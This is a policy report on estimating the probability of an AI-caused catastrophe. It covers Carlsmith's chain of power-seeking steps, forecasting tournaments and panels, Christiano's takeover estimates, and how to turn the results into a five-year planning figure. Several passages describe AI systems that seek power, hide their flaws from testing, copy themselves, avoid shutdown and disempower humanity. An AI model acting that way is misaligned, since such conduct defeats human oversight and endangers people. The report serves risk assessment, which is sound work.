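The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. At the study's rate, the expected number of core melts in American reactors is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 22%. There has been one, at Three Mile Island in 1979. Worldwide, the study's rate implies one melt, but five reactors have melted in three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the rate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rasmussen's team studied only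 two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. Still, three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of 1 in 6,700, within the factor of five that the team allowed for error.

The team admitted that it could not prove it had thought of every accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one important enough to change the result. Fukushima exposed a gap in that reasoning, because the estimate covered one reactor at a time and a single tsunami knocked out the cooling of three.

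A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis had already found the study's error margins "greatly understated", partly because the study could not properly quantify common-cause failures, the NRC reported. The committee could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by the industry contractor Science Applications, Inc., put the study's average 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. If core melts were 12 times rarer than Rasmussen's team thought, the chance of three accidents by now would have been about 1 in 10,000.

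In January 1979 the NRC disavowed the study's executive summary, which had compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. Two months later, the Three Mile Island accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as major contributors to the risk. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the accident rescued the method. The original study's fault trees had been more useful for finding weak points than for calculating the overall risk.

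### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used a chain of this kind to estimate the risk from AI systems that seek power. He considered systems that outperform the best people at important tasks such as science or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

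| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
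| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's two lowest figures, both 40%, are the parts of his argument most open to dispute. On the third step, he expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build. But a system has to behave well only in the situations it meets, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems unless the system actively hid them. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Governments might respond to harm on that scale with product recalls or bans, although competition could push companies to keep taking risks.

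The result ranged from about 1% with low inputs to 40% with high ones, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied from 1% to 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10% without publishing new figures for the steps. The original chain is now out of date, since its first step gives a one-in-three chance that nobody could build such systems even by 2070. Setting that step to 100% raises the product to 7.9%, and setting the first two steps to 100% raises it to 9.9%.

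The department cannot use this result directly in its plan. The estimate covers the period to 2070, leaves out deliberate misuse of AI, and ends in humanity losing power, which might happen without mass deaths. The inputs are also much weaker than Rasmussen's. Engineers have records of how often valves stick, but nobody has records of how often advanced AI systems seek power. A capable AI or a terrorist might also look for gaps in the safety system, which a valve does not do.

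### Errors in both directions

Long chains tend to make a risk look too small. People hesitate to call anything almost certain, and their underestimates multiply. If each of twelve steps really has a 99% chance, the product is 89%, but a cautious analyst who writes 90% each time gets 28%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already come true. Someone asked about Carlsmith's fifth step should picture a world in which companies have released unsafe systems and failed to prevent $1 trillion of damage. That world is probably worse at controlling AI than today's, so the fifth step should get a higher probability than it would if considered alone.

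A chain also leaves out every other route to the same end. For this reason, Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound, and thought the missing routes might add a percentage point or two. They can add much more. If there are five independent routes, each with a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats misaligned AI, harmful use, failures inside organisations and competitive pressure as separate pathways. It rejects any single multiplication covering all four and gives no overall probability.

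In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that listing the steps to disaster may bias people towards low estimates, and that they should instead ask what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This change can reverse the answer. Someone who gives 80% to each of five steps towards disaster gets a 33% chance of disaster. If the same person thinks safety requires five achievements and gives each 80%, they get a 33% chance of safety, and so a 67% chance of disaster.

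A single vivid story has the opposite effect. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break with an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion made the break easier to imagine. A detailed account of an AI that escapes, copies itself and builds a virus could mislead a minister in the same way, because each added detail makes the story more convincing even though it lowers the probability. Breaking the story into steps is a good defence, and Carlsmith warned that too few steps can hide how many things must go wrong.

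An analyst can check for both errors by estimating the chain to disaster and the chain to safety separately. If the two probabilities do not add up to 100%, at least one chain has a missing route or a badly judged step.

### When the inputs are uncertain

Uncertainty about the steps can raise the mean probability for the whole chain well above the median. Suppose an analyst thinks that each of six steps has a probability of either 30% or 90%, with the two equally likely. The average for each step is 60%, and the mean for the chain is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The median, with three steps at 30% and three at 90%, is 0.3³ × 0.9³, or 2.0%. The mean is higher because a few combinations give much larger results, such as the one in 64 that has all six steps at 90% and gives 53%.

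The health economist Alex Bates applied this idea to Carlsmith's chain in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their own probabilities, this time assuming that AGI had been invented and setting no deadline. He then used a computer to generate 5,000 artificial forecasts, picking one answer at random for each step. The risk was below 3% in about half of the forecasts and 50% or more in around one in twenty. Bates's best estimate was 1.6%, whereas multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%.

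The 1.6% is a geometric mean, which is lower here than the ordinary mean or the median. As with the reference classes, the ordinary mean is the right one when only one of the possible values is true and nobody knows which, so the department should not use 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. When the steps are drawn independently, the ordinary mean of the products equals the product of the means, so drawing them at random leaves the 18.7% essentially unchanged. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, one reader asked what could justify a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another defended a version of it as a good default for a different task, combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people.

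The other weakness, as Bates acknowledges, is the assumption that the steps are independent. If AI systems are hard to make safe, they may also be hard to contain, so the high values would tend to occur together. In the example with 30% and 90%, suppose the six steps are either all low or all high, and the two cases are equally likely. The mean is then half of 0.07% plus half of 53%, or 27%, nearly six times the result with independent steps.

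The spread of forecasts is still useful because it suggests what to investigate. Bates found that disagreement about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI contributed most to the gap between high and low risk forecasts, and recommended more research on that question.

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite an analysis that put the probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7% a year, with 90% confidence. Over a five-year plan, that is 0.005% to 30%. They argue that such a high upper limit is a reason to pay more attention, because officials know that many other risks are much lower. A very wide range can still tempt officials to ignore a risk altogether.

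### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the chain describes the danger correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it does not. Let X be the catastrophe. Either the argument behind the estimate is sound or it is flawed, and X can happen in both cases. The chance that the argument is sound and X happens is P(X|sound) × P(sound), where P(X|sound) means the probability of X if the argument is sound. The same holds for a flawed argument, so adding the two gives

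P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|flawed) × P(flawed)

A published estimate supplies only P(X|sound). Suppose that it is one in a million, that the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011

The chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the published figure. More than 90% of that chance comes from the possibility of a mistake.

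A 1% chance of a serious mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An error can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that didn't include radioactivity. In 1954 American weapons designers left one reaction out of their model of a hydrogen bomb, which exploded with 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

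Physicists used a chain of about 30 steps to argue that a particle collider on Long Island would not destroy the Earth, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored a selection effect, since observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X|flawed), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, may be very small. But nobody knows how small, and Ord and colleagues concede that it is the hardest term to estimate.

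The correction matters most for extremely low estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that the chance of an estimate being wrong can be far larger than the estimate itself, using the case of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at a later collider. Andrew Ng's estimate of a 1 in 10 million chance of human extinction through AI over a century has the same weakness. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that Ng's reasoning is flawed, and a 1% risk of extinction if it is, should put the risk at about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times Ng's figure. With Carlsmith's 5%, a 1% chance of error changes the answer by at most one percentage point.

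Critics say that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply does not justify dismissing the risk from AI, because researchers have described several ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A second, independent argument for safety helps more. If it would probably hold even when the first failed, the chance that both are flawed is much smaller.

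For AI, the chance that the chain is flawed is surely far above 1%. An analyst who thinks there is a 50% chance that the six steps misdescribe the danger must give half the weight in the final estimate to other evidence, such as reference classes or forecasters' judgement.

### What newer methods add

A fault tree cannot include an accident that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters so that fewer accidents are missed. The writers describe possible AI disasters in detail, the underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be, and officials combine the results before the cycle repeats. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at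 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the two groups independent, which should help prevent a gripping story from inflating the probability estimate. They also expect the exercise to reduce excessive pessimism, because underwriters can give a low probability to a scenario that depends on many unlikely details. They accept that some disasters will remain unimagined. The total will therefore omit some risk, even if every estimate in it is right. The underwriters know far more about bombs and buildings than about AI takeovers, so their figures for AI would still rest largely on judgement.

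Regulators already want such estimates. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on what it means. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. They explain that the nuclear industry's methods assume engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that people use for almost anything.

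They compare two proposals. One builds scenarios from the first hazard to the final harm and estimates the probability of each stage. The other uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on others. A Bayesian network can represent the link between unsafe AI and failed containment that Bates's method left out, and analysts can update it with evidence from new tests or incidents. But it needs a probability for every combination of an event's linked causes (32 for an event with five yes-or-no causes), and experts find these hard to supply.

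The workshop left open how detailed a model should be, how to combine expert opinion with test results, who should build and check the model, and how anyone would know it was right. Rasmussen's estimate has been tested against 20,000 reactor-years of operation, but no model of AI risk will be tested comparably on catastrophes. Ord and colleagues suggest testing such estimates on smaller, more common disasters. A department that commissions a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks could use it to predict next year's minor attacks, and put less trust in its estimate for the largest attacks if those predictions fail.

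## Using expert and forecaster estimates

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people for a number. Respondents may have thought about base rates, arrival dates or chains of causes, but they rarely record how they combined them. Their answers range from one in a million to one in two, partly because they disagree and partly because they were answering different questions.

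### A tournament that changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Of these, 89 were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a record of accuracy on short-term questions, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. From June to October they made forecasts, debated in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and revised their forecasts. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and good explanations.

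Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, reciprocal scoring, assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that the best way to predict others' forecasts is to look for the truth oneself. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questions whether extra effort helps when there is so little evidence.

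The XPT counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
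| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' probability of catastrophe is nearly six times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 35 times for 2030. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

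Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks themselves. The five AI experts who were best at this gave a median estimate of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for all AI experts. This could mean that better forecasters see less danger, but the superforecasters did well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts together.

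The choice of experts also affects the result. About 42% of the XPT's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

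### Why the two sides disagree

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

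Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case does not explain the gap. The two groups also largely agree that very capable AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The two groups differ much more over what happens next and how fast. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that an advanced AI could easily kill everyone. The worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans. It also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

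The two groups nearly agree about the risk over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable in that time. This agreement is of little use for a five-year plan, because the groups disagree about how much of the danger comes early.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would settle the disagreement by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Based on the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. METR's later finding on rogue deployments is related evidence but does not answer the question.

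### What experts and AI models predicted in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

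The panel also answered for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's probabilities were:

| Pace of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
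| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters on both sides said faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill 10% of humanity.

An analyst can use these two rows to update the panel's answer. If slow and rapid progress are equally likely, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.5 × 0.08% + 0.5 × 1%, or 0.54%. The survey closed five months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so a department that finds the assessment persuasive evidence of faster progress has reason to go above the panel's 0.3%. Faster progress would not justify an estimate above 1% unless the department also thinks the panel underestimated the risk from rapid progress.

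The Forecasting Research Institute has begun asking AI models the same kind of question. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median forecast of four leading models, each of which searches the web and submits a probability with a short explanation. On September 10, 2026, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

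Forecasts from AI models deserve some attention because, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a model matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test in July. But the test consists of ordinary questions that resolve soon. The four models can read LEAP's published results before they answer, so AIRO is not an independent check on the experts. The models' developers also influence how the models discuss the dangers of AI, which may raise or lower their estimates.

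### Higher figures, often for other events

Three other sources give much higher numbers. Saeri and colleagues questioned their 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, and the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers between rounds. If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 from dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and a 21% chance from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With practical safeguards, they put five of the 24 risks above 10%, down from 18, but still put all 24 above 5%. These probabilities cannot be added together because one disaster could count under several risks.

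Saeri and colleagues used a far lower threshold than LEAP's, since $100 billion in losses was enough to meet it. LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Their median estimate was 62% by 2050, 31 times their 2% for an event that kills 10% of humanity. At a constant hazard, 62% by 2050 is about 18% over five years, close to the top figures from Saeri and colleagues. Most of the apparent gap between the two groups of experts therefore comes from the threshold.

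In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25%, the middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question did not require AI to be the cause. It also grouped extinction with disempowerment, and one respondent put extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The respondents had mostly chosen their careers because they already considered these risks serious, so the survey is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

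Paul Christiano's warning in November 2026 is the most urgent of the three. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano called the risk "something like a coin flip" within three years if development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even if they did.

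In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He gave a 10% chance of a takeover within the year. If all the takeover risk comes from superintelligence, these estimates imply roughly a 30% chance of a takeover once it exists. That is six times the 5% chance of catastrophe that the department's two advisers assumed for dangerous AI. Christiano did not say that every takeover would kill a tenth of humanity, but he considered it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after one.

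### Comparing the figures year by year

Rearranging the formula for a constant hazard turns each probability P over T years into an average annual hazard:

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

For LEAP's estimate of 2% by 2050, T is about 24.6 years, so λ is 0.0202 / 24.6, or 0.08% a year. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates, where T runs from the date of each forecast to the end of its horizon.

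| Who gave the estimate | Event | Horizon | Probability | Average annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.03% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Same | 2100 | 12% | 0.16% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Same | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Same | 2050 | 2% | 0.08% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | Same | 2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% |
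| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Same | 2030 | 1% | 0.22% |
| AIRO models, 2026 | Same | 2030 | 0.47% | 0.11% |
| AIRO models, 2026 | Same | 2050 | 6% | 0.25% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction through AI | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Same | 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Sceptics in the 2023 follow-up | Existential catastrophe through AI | 2100 | 0.12% | 0.002% |
| Worried group in the 2023 follow-up | Same | 2100 | 20% | 0.29% |
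| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 0.39% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar, for each of 18 risks | 2030 | Over 10% | Over 2.1% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% | About 10.5% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover if development stays as fast as possible | Three years | About 50% | About 23% |

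A single average doesn't show how the annual hazard may change over time. In AIRO's models, the hazard averages 0.11% a year up to 2030, 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year in the second half of the century. Estimates from LEAP's experts vary much less, at 0.07%, 0.09% and 0.06% a year for the same periods.

### Which gaps are real

A gap between estimates is definitional if it would disappear once everyone answered the same question. Most of the gap between LEAP and the study by Saeri and colleagues comes from their different thresholds. Some of the gap between LEAP and the AI safety leaders is also definitional, since LEAP counts deaths from AI and the leaders counted loss of power from any cause. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds is conditional on developers continuing at full speed, so it is not directly comparable with an unconditional forecast.

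The XPT gap is real, because both groups answered the same question at the same time. The gap in the follow-up is also real, since 20% is about 170 times 0.12%. Christiano's disagreement with the panels is also too large for definitions to explain. Even if only one takeover in ten killed 10% of humanity, his 10% chance of takeover in the next year would imply a 1% chance of that many deaths, a hundred times AIRO's 0.01% for the next 12 months.

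In 2022, the XPT's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. The estimate in LEAP in 2026 was 2%, even though AI had advanced enormously in between. The two exercises recruited different people, so the lower estimate does not necessarily mean that experts have become less worried.

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. The XPT's organisers also surveyed the public, and people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff was surprised by the size of the effect, and expected it to be weaker among superforecasters and experts, who are used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could change a minister's decision.

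### How the forecasts compare with history

LEAP and AIRO also forecast catastrophes from any cause, so their forecasts can be compared with the historical rate of about 0.2% a year. LEAP's experts gave a probability of 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. AIRO's models gave 8.5% and 19% by the same years. The next table converts the forecasts for 2050, and those of the XPT's superforecasters, into annual hazards and subtracts the part due to AI.

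| Forecast to 2050 | All causes | AI | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 0.14% | 0.03% | 0.11% |
| LEAP experts | 0.17% | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| AIRO models | 0.37% | 0.25% | 0.11% |

(The subtraction is approximate, since the median forecaster for one question may not be the median for another.)

The estimates from the superforecasters, LEAP's experts and AIRO's models all put the risk from everything except AI at about 0.1% a year. This is half of Steinhardt's 0.2%, but it matches the direct count of past catastrophes. The estimates differ mainly in how much risk AI adds. AI raises the background rate by about a quarter in the superforecasters' estimate, nearly doubles it in the LEAP experts' estimate, and more than triples it in AIRO's models. Steinhardt's estimate for AI is higher than all three, at 0.4% a year.

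The agreement on other dangers is reassuring, though we would expect forecasters who know the same history to reach similar numbers. AIRO's one-year figures are harder to accept. Its models give a 0.04% chance of a catastrophe from any cause within 12 months, and a 0.03% chance of one from causes other than AI. Over the years to 2030, the same models imply about 0.15% a year from those other causes. Pandemics and nuclear war don't seem five times less likely next year than in the years that follow. A slow disaster may not kill 10% of humanity within 12 months, which could explain some of the difference, but the models may also be unreliable when probabilities are this small.

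### What the track record shows

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned how well AI would do on difficult tests, and both groups had underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to the results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
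| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because the same general progress in AI produced all of them. If they had been, multiplying the ratios in each row would make them 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3. That is useful evidence that the superforecasters expected AI to improve too slowly, but it is far from decisive.

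The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other subjects. Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. One explanation is that the experts expected more technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

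Forecasters' short-term accuracy in the XPT did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk, so the department cannot use it to choose between the more worried and less worried forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay advises anyone who must use these risk estimates to prefer those of forecasting specialists to those of AI experts, because specialists had forecast better in earlier research. The specialists did not forecast better in the XPT, which weakens that advice.

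Correcting the superforecasters' views on AI progress would do little to close the gap between their extinction estimates and those of the AI experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates fell only from about nine to six. Most of their disagreement is about what AGI would do, and mathematics scores provide little evidence about that.

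Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical puzzles, that year, and AI then solved one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that forecasting techniques that work in nearly every other field seem to fail for AI progress, although some specialists dispute that there is a problem. The same bias could make AIRO's near-term figures too low. Its estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when progress over the next six months was assumed to be near the top of each model's forecast range.

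Individual forecasters in the XPT also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Predicting no change works well when most of the questions concern unlikely events that don't happen. Sempere (2023) explains in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that if a pandemic has a 2% chance of striking each year, then until one strikes, a forecaster who correctly says 2% will have a worse record than one who says almost zero. The wait has an even chance of lasting more than 34 years.

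### Can anyone detect an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can show that a forecaster systematically overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability, p, and G does the same, except that it says 1% whenever p is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and each answer earns a logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

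F is the better forecaster, but only on questions where p is below 1%. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is on the order of ε², or 0.0001, where ε is G's floor of 0.01. Luck makes each forecaster's score on a single question vary much more than that, with a variance of about 0.1, so the noise in an average over N questions is about √(0.1/N). Making the noise much smaller than 0.0001 takes around 100 million questions.

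The number is so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical whenever p is 1% or more, and all the luck on those questions cancels out. Only the rare events can separate them:

- If the event does not happen, F beats G by about ε − p.
- If the event happens, G beats F by ln(ε/p).

For values of p spread evenly between 0 and ε, F's average advantage on these rare-event questions works out at about ε/4. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε/4. F's total advantage after N questions is then Nε/4, and its standard deviation is √(Nε/4). For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the total must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which gives

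N = 1.645² × (ε/4) / (ε/4)² = 10.8/ε ≈ 1,100

Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so a general set of shared questions would have to contain about 110,000, roughly a thousandth of 100 million. If the two forecasters were tested only on rare events, they would need about 1,100 questions. An exact calculation gives closer to 1,400, because the normal approximation is rough when only about seven of the events would happen.

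Using shared questions also reduces the number of questions needed for the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it needs around a trillion questions. With shared questions it needs about 80,000, or 800 if all of them concern rare events.

G's forecasts for rare events are on average only twice the true probability, and larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who says 1% with one who says one in a million. Suppose both forecast 300 independent events and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A few hundred questions are therefore enough to cast serious doubt on a forecaster who routinely says 1% when the true probability is one in a million.

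Their claim that nobody can detect such errors is therefore wrong as a general statement, but part of their objection still holds. The calculation needs hundreds of independent questions about events that are known to be rare, and only 38 XPT questions of any kind were settled in the first three years. A tester could assemble enough questions about coups, bank failures and large earthquakes, but someone who scored well on those could still be badly wrong about AI. This is the reference class problem again, and asking more questions does not solve it.

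Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so someone unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% does best to report the average of the possible values, which lies near the top of the range. They treat this as a source of inflated estimates, but the average is the right number for a department to use, as it was with the reference classes.

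### A figure for the five-year plan

The department can use the panels' forecasts as a starting point for its 2027 to 2031 plan. Adding up the yearly hazards gives about a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe in that period from LEAP's forecasts, and about 0.75% from AIRO's.

Neither number accounts for the possibility that Christiano is right. If his annual figure held throughout the plan and half of all takeovers killed a tenth of humanity, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 20%. A minister who gives his view a 2% weight adds 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is more than LEAP's entire figure. Many sceptics would give it less than 2%, but the accuracy record gives them no strong grounds for ruling it out.

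## Weighing a small probability against the cost of acting

Once the department has settled on a probability, it has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. American agencies make such decisions about road safety with cost-benefit analysis, which compares the monetary value of a reduction in risk with the cost of achieving it. They therefore need a price for a small change in a person's chance of dying.

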